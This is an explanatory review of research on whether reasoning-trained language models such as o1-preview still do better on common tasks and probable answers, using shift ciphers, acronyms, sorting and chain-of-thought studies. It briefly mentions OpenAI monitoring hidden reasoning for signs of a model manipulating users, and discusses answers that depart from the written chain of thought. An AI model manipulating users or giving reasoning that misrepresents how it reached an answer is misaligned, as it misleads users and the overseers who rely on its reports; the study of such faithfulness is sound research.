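# Whether reasoning-trained language models lose sensitivity to task and output frequency

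## Task frequency, output probability and why they affect language models

Large language models, the systems behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. They learn to do this from huge collections of text, mostly from the internet, and their other abilities, from translation to programming, come from that training. In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that, because of this training, the models of that time did better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare, and did better when the correct answer was a likely string of words. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, developers have been training models further to work through a problem at length before answering. It is not obvious how much of the earlier sensitivity to task frequency and output probability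 these reasoning models should have kept.

Ciphers are the clearest examples. A shift cipher, or rot-n, replaces each letter with the one n places later in the alphabet. In rot-13, the most common version online, "Well" becomes "Jryy"; in rot-12 it becomes "Iqxx". Decoding means counting back along the alphabet, and a person who can count back 13 places can count back 12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the rot-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." but decoded the rot-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

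With the cipher kept at rot-13, GPT-4's accuracy still depended on the message, even though decoding always means shifting each letter back 13 places. It decoded ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", correctly 51% of the time, but jumbled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", 13% of the time.

Rot-13 and rot-12 are a common and a rare variant of the same task. They use the same procedure and differ only in task frequency, which is how often examples of a task appear in the text a model learned from. The sentence and the jumble differ in output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a string of text, regardless of the question. A frequency gap is a difference within either pair in accuracy or in how much text a model writes before it answers.

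### From next-word prediction to reasoning models

Training begins with next-word prediction, also called autoregression. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. The training procedure compares this forecast with the word that really came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same passage would give that word a higher probability another time. After "I wrote a", a well-trained model gives "letter" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words.)

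The same exercise teaches tasks. A page containing "17 + 34 =" and the answer is an example of addition, and a forum post that explains a rot-13 message is an example of decoding. Nobody plans how many examples of each task a model gets, so the number depends on how often people happened to write them down.

Reasoning models go through a further stage, usually reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good results instead of supplying text to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The researchers took a network that had already learned next-word prediction and gave it questions with checkable answers. They rewarded a correct final answer and the required layout, reasoning first and answer second, but did not constrain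 what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. OpenAI, in its developer documentation page *o1*, says that its o1 models are also trained with reinforcement learning and produce a long internal chain of thought before they reply.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models write one by default, while older models did so on request. Its tokens are called thinking tokens, or "reasoning tokens" in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. OpenAI charges for these tokens but does not show them through its API, though their number still gives a rough measure of effort. Guo and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1, the finished successor to R1-Zero, used fewer tokens on simple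 tasks and more on complex ones, but still sometimes wrote far too much for easy questions.

This second stage might weaken frequency effects because next-word prediction favours text that resembles other text, while a reward for correct answers gives no credit for a fluent but wrong sentence. But the reward acts on a network that next-word prediction has already shaped, and the model still produces its chain of thought one probable token after another.

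### Measuring frequency and probability

To estimate task frequency, McCoy and colleagues counted phrases in C4, a large public collection of web text. For ciphers, they searched for "Caesar cipher", "shift cipher" and every label from rot-1 to rot-25, then read the results and removed false matches, such as a gene named ROT2. Rot-13 was more than 100 times as common as rot-12. For sorting, they compared "in alphabetical order", which occurs more than 95,000 times in C4, with "in reverse alphabetical order", which occurs 629 times, a ratio of about 150 to 1.

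These counts only approximate how often each task appears in OpenAI's training text. That text is not public, so the counts come from C4, and a page that mentions a cipher may not contain an example of it. The one visible mismatch is that GPT-4 did better on rot-1 (82%) and rot-3 (76%) than on rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. The researchers guess that rot-1 and rot-3 appear more in texts that explain ciphers, while rot-13 appears in forum posts, and that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of the two. The counts are therefore good enough to separate common tasks from rare ones, but not to rank the common ones.

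McCoy and colleagues measured output probability with GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. A sentence's log probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities GPT-2 gives each token, given the tokens before it. It is a negative number, and it is closer to zero for more likely sentences. The researchers took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, which had an average log probability of −58.4. They made a less likely set, averaging −86.3, by replacing some words with improbable but grammatical ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in each sentence of that second set, except the first and last, to make a third set that averaged −144.5.

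The comparison is fair because the three sets of sentences differed in little besides the probability of the output. All three averaged 98.7 characters per sentence, and GPT-2 assigned their rot-13 encodings similar average log probabilities, between −302.6 and −306.9.

### The "Embers of Autoregression" experiments

The 2023 preprint covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. These were ordinary language models that predate reasoning-trained models, so the results are not direct evidence about systems in use today.

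The researchers tested the five models on 11 tasks: shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, acronyms, reversing a list of words, swapping articles with neighbouring words, counting, sorting, multiplication, a linear function, and recalling the birthdays of public figures. Most conditions had 100 examples, but acronyms had 1,000 and counting had 30 for each number from 1 to 100. The researchers simply asked for the answer and set the models to return their most probable output every time instead of sampling at random.

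Seven comparisons set a common variant against a rare one. GPT-4's scores in the preprint give the flavour.

| Task | Common variant | Accuracy | Rare variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 50% or above | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Encoding into Pig Latin | Usual ending, -ay | 39% | Invented ending, -uv | 13% |
| Forming an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
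| Applying a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and web pages often give examples of it. The other function has no known use.

Greater difficulty does not explain GPT-4's low scores on the rare cipher shifts. GPT-4 scored 50% or above on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all 22 others. If longer shifts were harder, its score on a shift of 2 should fall between its scores on shifts of 1 and 3, but it scored 82% on a shift of 1, 2% on a shift of 2 and 76% on a shift of 3. Difficulty may partly explain the results for second-letter acronyms, since the second letter of a word is less exposed than the first.

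Sorting provides a cleaner control. Reverse alphabetical order is rare, but descending numerical order is not. C4 contains "in descending order" 31,378 times and "in ascending order" 21,562 times. If sorting in reverse were difficult in itself, GPT-4 should also have done worse at sorting numbers in descending order, but it was correct 80% of the time, compared with 82% for ascending order. The accuracy gap between the two directions therefore appeared only where the reverse order was rare, which is about as strong as the evidence can be without control over the training text. In a similar check on the linear functions, the researchers chose inputs for which both functions gave the same answers, and GPT-4 still scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one.

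Results for the other models were mostly similar, with some exceptions. Claude 3 decoded several rare shifts well, though it also had a peak at 13. Llama 3's small advantage on the familiar linear function could have been due to chance. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on every shift, so its results could not show a gap between common and rare shifts. A ceiling effect also hides a real difference, because scores in both conditions are near 100%. This is the greater concern for strong reasoning models on short ciphers.

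GPT-4's cipher scores look like the product of recall, which means producing an answer or a procedure from stored associations with material seen in training. Inference would mean applying a rule that works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar cases. If GPT-4 had reliably used such a rule on rot-1 and rot-3, its accuracy would not drop sharply on rot-2. Claude 3's record on rare shifts suggests that it had something closer to a general rule.

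Output probability had effects of similar size. GPT-4 restored the order of a reversed word list 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a jumble. For decoding Pig Latin, the figures were 83% and 28%. Accuracy on acronyms fell less, from 76% when they spelled a common word to 67% when they spelled a rare one. Article swapping showed the widest difference, 83% against 2%, but there the scrambled sentence is part of the question as well as the answer, and it takes further experiments to attribute the difference to the answer. Some numbers are also more common than others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a task of counting the letters in a list, where GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the total was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

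The models' mistakes are as informative as their scores. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences, encoded the result in rot-13, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the expected original word more often than the altered one. For example, names that "were chanted for security reasons" became names that "were changed". With rare shifts, the output was often unrelated to the message. When asked to decode a rot-10 sentence about a university professor, GPT-4 replied with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

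The study also tested the probability of the input, which mattered much less. Input probability had a large effect only on birthdays, which a model cannot work out if they were not in its training data.

### The Bayesian explanation

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these results from an argument about what next-word prediction requires. A model with a coded message in front of it has to find the most probable continuation, the output with the highest P(output | input). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, splits that quantity up:

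P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

The divisor is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect how they compare, and only two factors matter. The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability that the cipher would have produced the message if the candidate were the plain text. The prior, P(output), is the output probability already described, and it does not depend on the message.

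The prior should not affect how a cipher is decoded. Only one plain text can produce a given rot-13 message, so every other candidate has a true likelihood of zero, and zero times any prior is still zero. But a neural network learns likelihoods from examples, and rarely learns them perfectly, so it gives wrong candidates a small likelihood instead of zero. The prior can then influence which candidate the network chooses.

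An example with invented numbers shows how much the prior can affect the answer. Suppose the message is FGNM in rot-13, which decodes to STAZ, perhaps a product code. A likely wrong answer is STAY, which differs by one letter. When comparing two candidates, the final odds are the odds from the evidence multiplied by the odds from the prior. Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours STAZ by 20 to 1, but STAY is 1,000 times more likely in English. The final odds then favour STAY by 50 to 1 (1,000 divided by 20). If the model's reading improves until it favours STAZ by 100,000 to 1 and the prior stays the same, the final odds favour STAZ by 100 to 1.

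If the correct answer is instead STAY, the evidence and the prior both favor it, and the odds are 20,000 to 1 in its favor even with the poor reading. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to these odds would almost always get STAY right. It would get STAZ right about 2% of the time with the poor reading and 99% of the time with the good one. The better reading would therefore shrink the accuracy gap between the likely and the unlikely answer from 98 percentage points to one, without any change in the preference for ordinary English.

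Task frequency affects how reliably a model can use the input as evidence for the correct output. A model trained on few examples of rot-12 has noisier likelihoods for that task, so the evidence is weaker and the prior determines the output more often. In the extreme case, the likelihoods are nearly flat and the model produces a very probable piece of English, such as Hamlet's soliloquy. On this account, the two effects are connected, and low output probability should reduce accuracy most on the rarest tasks.

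McCoy and colleagues describe the problem that a language model is trained to solve, and expect the model to behave roughly as if it were multiplying a likelihood by a prior. They do not claim that it actually performs this calculation. Ku and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a Bayesian model can illuminate a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. However, the theory predicts the direction of effects and not their size, so it could not have predicted GPT-4's scores of 51% and 13%.

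Frequency gaps should narrow in reasoning models. A chain of thought lets a model decode one letter at a time, which is easier than decoding a whole sentence at once, so the evidence for the right answer should grow much stronger while the prior stays the same. The gap for a particular message closes once this evidence outweighs the prior's preference for the likeliest wrong answer, but that need not happen for every message. Noisy reasoning, which is step-by-step inference where each step has some chance of error, becomes less accurate as the number of steps grows. When an error leaves the answer in doubt, the more probable string regains its advantage. Some unlikely answers also face much stronger competition from similar, more probable strings than STAZ does.

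The theory is therefore consistent with a remaining gap in a reasoning model, and also with high scores on rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks and answers are harder than others for these systems, not that the systems cannot do them. When they had GPT-4 work step by step on shift ciphers, its accuracy rose substantially and both gaps remained. A reasoning model would count against the theory if it still made many mistakes, but made them as often on common tasks and likely answers as on rare tasks and unlikely answers.

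## Step-by-step prompting on letter-shift ciphers

The gaps that remained when GPT-4 worked step by step could have come from occasional mistakes in applying a general rule, or from filling in remembered letters and plausible words instead. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) ran a larger experiment on the same task to distinguish between these explanations.

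The first version of their paper covered only GPT-4, and the published version added Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, a later release of Meta's model. None of the three is a reasoning model. The figures below come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### The words, the shifts and the prompts

Each trial used a single seven-letter word instead of a sentence. The researchers chose only words that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens, so that differences in tokenization would not affect the results. They used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each word was after the phrase "The word is", picked five evenly spaced log probabilities, and formed a bin from the 150 words nearest to each. GPT-4 decoded 100 words from each bin, and the other 50 in each bin were used to check a statistical model of its performance. The shifts ran from 1 to 25, and the prompt always stated the shift.

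There were four prompts, all built on one worked example in which "fgnl" decodes to "stay" in rot-13:

- The standard prompt gave the coded word and its answer, with no steps in between.
- The text prompt decoded the example one letter per line (f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y) and asked GPT-4 to do the same. McCoy and colleagues had tried several step-by-step formats, and this one worked best.
- The math prompt numbered the alphabet from 0 to 25. GPT-4 had to turn each letter into its number, subtract the shift, wrap around at 26 and turn the result back into a letter. For example, f is 5, and 5 − 13 is −8, which wraps around to 18, or s.
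- The number prompt dropped the letters altogether. GPT-4 received a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 and had to return 18, 19, 0, 24.

In the text prompt, the chain has one line per letter but doesn't show the counting behind each line. To get from f to s, the model has to move 13 places along the alphabet internally while producing a single line. These hidden moves are the steps that matter for the noise predictions below.

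### What each process predicts

On many tasks the common version is also the easy one, so a high score on it could come from either recall or inference. Shift ciphers separate these explanations because the simplest shift is 1 but the most common is 13. If a model can count in both directions, 13 is also the hardest shift. Decoding a shift of n then takes min(n, 26 − n) moves per letter, so rot-25 takes one move forward, while rot-13 takes 13 moves in either direction. Rot-1 and rot-3 are less useful here because they are both common and easy.

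Prabhakar and colleagues worked out what accuracy would look like under four processes. Three of these were symbolic reasoning, which applies a rule without error; memorization, their word for recall; and probabilistic reasoning, which chooses the most likely output given the input, so the answer's prior probability affects the choice.

| Process | Accuracy across shifts 1 to 25 | Likely and unlikely words |
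|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | Flat at 100% | No difference |
| Noisy reasoning | Falls as min(n, 26 − n) grows, with its lowest point at 13 | No difference |
| Memorization | High on common shifts, with a spike at 13 | No difference |
| Probabilistic reasoning | No particular shape | Higher for likely words |

A model can combine these processes, in which case the patterns add up.

A hypothetical error rate shows how much noise should lower accuracy on rot-13. Suppose that GPT-4 gets 1% of its single-place moves wrong, that the errors are independent, and that any error spoils the word. A seven-letter word in rot-4 takes 7 × 4 = 28 moves, so the model gets it right with probability 0.99^28, or about 75%. In rot-13 the word takes 91 moves, and 0.99^91 is about 40%. Rot-12 and rot-14 take 84 moves each, which gives about 43%. Accuracy on rot-25 would be 93% if the model counts forward,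 which takes only seven moves, but 17% if it can only count backward, which takes 175.

Noise alone would therefore make rot-13 the worst shift of all, slightly below its neighbours. A spike there needs another cause.

### GPT-4's accuracy

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With the text prompt, it averaged 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered at the highest shifts, as expected if the model reasons noisily and can shift letters in either direction, but it also spiked at 13. Accuracy was much higher for likely words than for unlikely ones, rising in rot-13 from 26% for the least probable bin to 70% for the most probable.

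To check these impressions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. The factors were min(n, 26 − n), the frequency of the shift in C4, the log probability of the correct word, and the log probability of the coded input. The first three had clear effects (p < 10^−15 for each), but the input's probability did not.

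The frequency result is less secure than that p-value suggests. The experiment has hundreds of words for every shift but only 25 shifts, and one of them, rot-13, is far more common than the rest. The estimated effect of frequency therefore depends heavily on whatever is special about rot-13.

Besides being common, rot-13 is its own inverse, so moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter. For the other shifts, direction matters, and GPT-4 often got it wrong. The researchers found that the letters in its chains for rot-20 to rot-23 had one peak at the correct shift and another at 26 − n, which is the result of counting the short distance in the wrong direction. On rot-13 that mistake doesn't change the answer, and the regression has no term for this advantage. Some of the spike at rot-13 could therefore come from symmetry rather than frequency. Symmetry can't explain GPT-4's earlier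 peaks at rot-1 and rot-3 without steps, though, because neither shift is its own inverse.

GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly with the number prompt, and most of its remaining failures were replies that hit the length limit. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the abilities it needed to decode almost every word. They also conclude that its chains of thought on the letter version cannot have been symbolic reasoning, because it would then have scored as well with letters as with numbers.

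The number prompt may simply be easier because it replaces counting through the alphabet with a single subtraction. The math prompt partly addresses this possibility, since it used the same subtraction and supplied the numbers for all the letters. GPT-4 did better with it than with the text prompt, but its accuracy was still highest on the most common shifts, including 13, although subtracting 13 is no easier than subtracting 12. The difficulty seems to come from using letters, which adds two conversions per letter and introduces familiar words and ciphers that a list of numbers does not.

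Two further tests showed that GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters, so that they could influence what it wrote next. In one, the researchers asked it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In the other, they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Accuracy was about as low as with no steps at all, and many answers were words such as "encryption" and "Javascript", which fit the topic of the prompt rather than the message.

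In the other test, they corrupted the worked example, either by inserting random letters or by describing rot-13 but demonstrating rot-14. Accuracy hardly changed, so GPT-4 apparently took the layout from the example and the cipher from its training.

### Answers that depart from the written chain

Each line of the chain gives one letter. Prabhakar and colleagues joined these letters and compared the result with GPT-4's final answer for rot-4 and rot-13, using 100 likely and 100 unlikely words for each cipher. The two would always match if the model simply copied the letters into its answer.

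| Cipher and words | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain wrong, answer wrong | Total chains right | Total answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 26 | 53 |
| Rot-4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 21 | 8 |
| Rot-13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 16 | 70 |
| Rot-13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 16 | 26 |

For likely words in rot-13, GPT-4's chain was right in 16 cases and its answer in 70, so most of its correct answers followed a chain that spelled something else. For unlikely words in rot-4, the chain was right in 21 cases and the answer in 8. When GPT-4 correctly spelled out an unlikely rot-4 word, it gave a different word as its answer two times out of three.

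The preference for probable text explains both departures, since it can lead a model to answer STAY after its chain spells STAZ. That answer is correct if the word was STAY and the chain got the last letter wrong, but incorrect if the word was STAZ. The preference should therefore correct more errors when the right answer is a likely word and introduce more when it is an unlikely one, and the counts for both ciphers show this pattern.

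A later OpenAI model made a similar mistake. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a case in which GPT-4o decoded the nonsense phrase "udnler coptzh" in rot-3. Its letter-by-letter work was correct and should have produced "rakibo zlmqwe", but it answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first nonsense word with an English one.

Word probability also had a somewhat stronger effect in rot-4, the rarer shift. The odds of a correct answer were about 13 times higher for likely words than for unlikely ones in rot-4, and about 7 times higher in rot-13. The Bayesian explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but with 100 words in each group, it could be due to chance.

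These counts seem to conflict with a general statement in the same paper. Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's overall accuracy is generally lower than its faithful accuracy, the score it would have got if its answers had always followed its chains. In the table, overall accuracy is higher in three of the four groups, and lower only for unlikely words in rot-4. The general statement covers all 25 shifts, so it may hold for most of the others. But even on rot-4, which is not a common shift, the counts for likely words go against it by 53 to 26. The contrast between likely and unlikely words is safer to rely on than any claim that departing from the chain usually lowers accuracy.

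Prabhakar and colleagues also write on their conference poster that individual chain steps are usually correct. This is compatible with the low totals in the table because a chain counts as correct only if all seven letters are correct. If each letter is correct 80% of the time and errors are independent, only 21% of chains are correct.

GPT-4's rot-13 chains were also correct too often for noise to be the only influence on them. Between 21% and 26% of its rot-4 chains were correct. Rot-13 takes more than three times as many hidden moves, so if every move were equally error-prone, about 1% of rot-13 chains would be correct. The actual figure was 16% for both kinds of word. Something was already helping GPT-4 with rot-13 as it wrote the individual letters. It may have remembered that f goes with s, or benefited from the symmetry between shifting forward and backward.

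### The two-path account

GPT-4's faulty reasoning chains were much more likely to end in the right answer in rot-13 than in rot-4. For likely words, 65% of faulty rot-13 chains did so, compared with 46% of faulty rot-4 chains. For unlikely words, the figures were 23% and 1%.

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two paths to an answer in rot-13. It could combine the letters from its chain of thought, or use what it had memorized to go directly from the coded word to the plain one. The final answer might reflect both, so the direct path could make up for errors in the chain. For rot-4, GPT-4 may have had only the first path.

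The results for unlikely words are the better evidence for this. With a likely word, GPT-4 could repair a faulty chain under any cipher by choosing the nearest ordinary word. That works poorly for unlikely words, yet GPT-4 still recovered in 19 of 100 cases with rot-13, compared with 1 in 100 with rot-4.

Earlier tests without step-by-step prompting also give independent evidence that GPT-4 could decode rot-13 directly. It often decoded rot-13 correctly but almost never rot-4, and McCoy and colleagues found that its rot-13 answers were on average only 3.4 single-character edits from the correct sentence, compared with 68.4 for rot-10. So even when GPT-4 got some words wrong, it could decode much of the rot-13 text without intermediate steps.

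Research on other tasks has found silent corrections too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for cases where a model makes an error in one step and later continues as if it had not, without mentioning the mistake. It found them only where the model had probably seen the test question in training, which is consistent with a remembered answer replacing the result of a faulty chain. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. In one of the two examples given, the model relied on memorized knowledge that happened to be correct.

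In the other example, however, the model partly recognized its mistake and corrected it in a later step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates these two kinds of recovery. The researchers inserted wrong numbers into the reasoning chains for math word problems, then checked whether the model acknowledged the error before reaching the right answer. A correct answer after a wrong step therefore does not by itself show that the model recalled the answer. The cipher results are stronger evidence of recall because the text prompt goes straight from the last letter to the answer, with no step for checking.

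A possible alternative to the two-path account is that faulty rot-13 chains were closer to the right word on average than faulty rot-4 chains, and so easier to fix without a second path. A rot-4 chain that shifts in the wrong direction throughout gets every letter wrong, while the same mistake doesn't change the answer in rot-13. The table records whether a chain was wrong but not how many letters were wrong. Comparing chains with the same number of wrong letters would help decide between the two explanations.

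### What one task can establish

Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, and say that few others separate memorization from reasoning so cleanly. It is therefore hard to know how far the results extend. Most problems have no equivalent to the number of places each letter is shifted, which both measures a cipher's difficulty and distinguishes its common version from rare ones.

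Their conclusion that GPT-4 was partly reasoning also depends on what counts as reasoning. The main evidence is that accuracy fell as the number of moves grew and recovered when a shorter route was available. Accuracy would follow the same pattern in a model that had learned which letters are neighbours but could reliably link only a few such facts. One could call that a noisy rule or a collection of small habits, and accuracy scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart. The scores are evidence against pure memorization of whole ciphers, however, because that would not make rot-25 easier than rot-20.

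The prompts also limited GPT-4's chain of thought. It wrote one line per letter, within a maximum of 200 tokens, and was not told to check the result. A model with more room could write out the counting for each letter, try shifting the other way if the first direction gave nonsense, and compare its final word with the letters it had decoded.

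## The tests of OpenAI's o1-preview

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that could reason at length before answering. OpenAI claimed in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its own mistakes and to try a different approach when one was not working. Both abilities should help with ciphers.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first direct test of a reasoning model for sensitivity to both task frequency and output probability. McCoy and colleagues repeated many of their 2023 experiments on o1-preview and posted the paper on 2 October, 20 days after the model's release. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, so other researchers can no longer repeat the tests there.

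### The model and the choice of tasks

The tests used o1-preview-2024-09-12 with its default settings. o1-preview worked through each problem before answering, whereas GPT-4's earlier scores came from answering at once. Some of o1-preview's lead could come from the extra steps alone, since GPT-4 also improved when it decoded ciphers step by step.

The researchers could see how many thinking tokens each chain of thought contained, but could not read the chain itself. OpenAI said it hid the chains for several reasons, including user experience and competitive advantage. The company also wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user, without showing users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies.

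Each answer from o1-preview was also fairly expensive, so the researchers left out tasks with large datasets and ran seven of the original 11. Counting was one of the four they dropped, so there is no o1-preview result to compare with GPT-4's trouble with totals of 29. The researchers also did not test the effect of input probability, which had been small in most of the earlier tasks.

### Likely and unlikely answers

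McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview on four tasks, each with likely and unlikely answers: decoding shift ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles with the words before them, and reversing a list of words. The model was more accurate on likely answers in all four. On ciphers, it correctly decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely ones, which were jumbles of words.

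GPT-4 had scored 51% and 13% on the same two sets, so o1-preview did much better on both. But the gap between the sets did not shrink: it was 38 percentage points for GPT-4 and 45 for o1-preview. With 100 sentences in each set, that increase could easily be due to chance.

A better model can have an equally large gap between ordinary and jumbled sentences because GPT-4 left so much room for improvement on the ordinary ones. On the Bayesian account, reading the letters more reliably raises accuracy on ordinary sentences first and on jumbled ones only later. The gap can therefore stay the same or even widen as a model improves, and it closes only when the model also gets most of the unlikely answers right. o1-preview had not reached that point on ciphers. It had come further on article swapping, where it did particularly well compared with the earlier models.

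The scores do not show why o1-preview made errors on the jumbles. It may have read the letters correctly and then replaced an odd word with a more natural one, as GPT-4 did when it changed "chanted" to "changed". Or it may have misread a few letters in every kind of sentence, but could correct them only where the surrounding words made the right word obvious. In the first case, the preference for probable text causes the error. In the second, it only fails to correct one. The altered-word test from the 2023 study could help distinguish these cases, but McCoy and colleagues do not report one for o1-preview.

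In all four tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely, which is consistent with the accuracy scores. The researchers compared medians, so a few extremely long chains of thought could not have produced the difference. Answer length does not explain it in the cipher and reversal datasets either, because McCoy and colleagues had matched the likely and unlikely answers for length. The model may have rechecked its work when a decoded message looked like nonsense, but this is a guess without the chains of thought.

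### Equal scores on common and rare tasks

Unlike output frequency, task frequency at first seemed to have little effect on o1-preview's performance. The researchers gave the model five pairs of common and rare tasks, and it did about equally well on both tasks in each pair.

| Common variant | Rare variant | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Decoding rot-12 | Nearly identical | Far more for rot-12 |
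| Encoding into Pig Latin with -ay | The same with -uv | Similar | Almost the same |
| Acronyms from first letters | Acronyms from second letters | 100% and 99.9% | Far more for second letters |
| (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | Similar | Almost the same |
| Alphabetical sorting | Reverse alphabetical sorting | Similar | Almost the same |

This was a big change from the five earlier models, which had all done much worse on the rare task in at least some pairs.

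Because of the ceiling effect, the two tasks could have equal scores even if one was harder. If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 alphabetical lists and one per 100 reverse lists, its error rate is ten times as high on the rare task. But on a test of 100 lists of each kind, it will probably score 100% on the alphabetical lists and 99% or 100% on the reverse lists. If the lists were harder and mistakes were 20 times as frequent, the error rates would be 2% and 20%, and the same test would probably reveal the difference.

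Scores on the ciphers were further from the maximum. o1-preview scored 92% on ordinary rot-13 sentences, which left room for a visible drop on rot-12, but it did not do visibly worse on that cipher. Even so, 100 sentences per cipher are too few to rule out a true difference of several percentage points.

Token counts, unlike accuracy, have no ceiling at 100%, and they differed for two of the pairs. o1-preview used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, and far more on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but in both the text and the abstract the rare tasks take more tokens. The acronym difference is striking because accuracy was almost perfect on both variants. Each variant had 1,000 examples in the earlier study, so a score of 99.9% means a single mistake.

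Rarity may not fully explain that extra text. Second letters could take more work even if acronyms of this kind were common, because a model may have to spell out each word to find them. This objection applies less to the cipher result. Rot-12 requires one fewer move per letter than rot-13, so counting alone should have made it take slightly less text.

For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, o1-preview used almost the same number of tokens on the common and rare variants. These three pairs therefore provide no evidence of a frequency gap by either measure on the original datasets. This result matters most for the linear functions, because GPT-4 had scored zero on the rare one, and neither function is obviously easier for a model that does the arithmetic step by step.

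### Harder versions of two tasks

To get below the ceiling, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder and compared the common and rare variants again.

The new sorting test used lists in which every word began with the letter i, so the first letter was never enough to decide which of two words came first, whereas it usually was in the original lists. "Insect" and "inside", for example, first differ at the fourth letter. On the new lists, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, although it had done about equally well at both on the original lists.

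The new gap could be due to rarity, but the researchers did not repeat the control with descending numbers that made their earlier sorting result convincing. Without an equivalent control, using long numbers that begin with the same digits, they cannot rule out that reverse sorting is simply harder when the words are similar. A model might, for example, sort the list alphabetically and then reverse it, which gives it another chance to drop or misplace a word. o1-preview probably did not do this on the original lists, since it used about as many tokens in both directions, but the researchers do not report token counts for the harder lists.

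The researchers made the cipher task harder by using less likely answers. They compared rot-13, the more common cipher, with rot-12 on ordinary sentences, grammatical sentences with improbable words, and jumbles of words. o1-preview decoded the ordinary sentences about equally well in both ciphers, but it was more accurate in rot-13 on both of the less likely sets. A test that used only ordinary English would not have shown this difference.

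In this experiment, the effect of task frequency depended on output probability, as the Bayesian explanation predicts. For example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that the coded letters favour the right answer by 10,000 to 1 in rot-13, but only by 500 to 1 in rot-12, because the model has seen fewer examples of rot-12. Suppose also that the model samples answers in proportion to the final odds (evidence times prior).

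| Probability of the right answer as English | Rot-13 | Rot-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to that of its closest rival | 10,000 to 1 in favour: above 99.9% correct | 500 to 1 in favour: 99.8% correct |
| 1,000 times lower than that of its closest rival | 10 to 1 in favour: 91% correct | 2 to 1 against: 33% correct |

The evidence from rot-12 is 20 times weaker in both rows. The resulting drop is less than one percentage point when the right answer is as likely as its rival, but 58 points when the rival is much more likely. A model can therefore learn a rare cipher well enough for everyday messages but still be much less reliable on strange ones.

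Other explanations could produce a similar pattern. When scores on easy cases are already close to 100%, any second source of difficulty has little room to lower them. If rot-12 were harder for o1-preview for some reason unrelated to its training text, the difference would also show up mainly on the less likely sentences.

One obvious candidate is the symmetry of rot-13. Shifting a letter 13 places gives the same result in either direction, so GPT-4's mistakes in direction were harmless, and o1-preview's may have been too. Comparing rot-3 with rot-2 would avoid this problem because neither has that symmetry. Rot-3 is the more common of the two, while rot-2 needs fewer moves.

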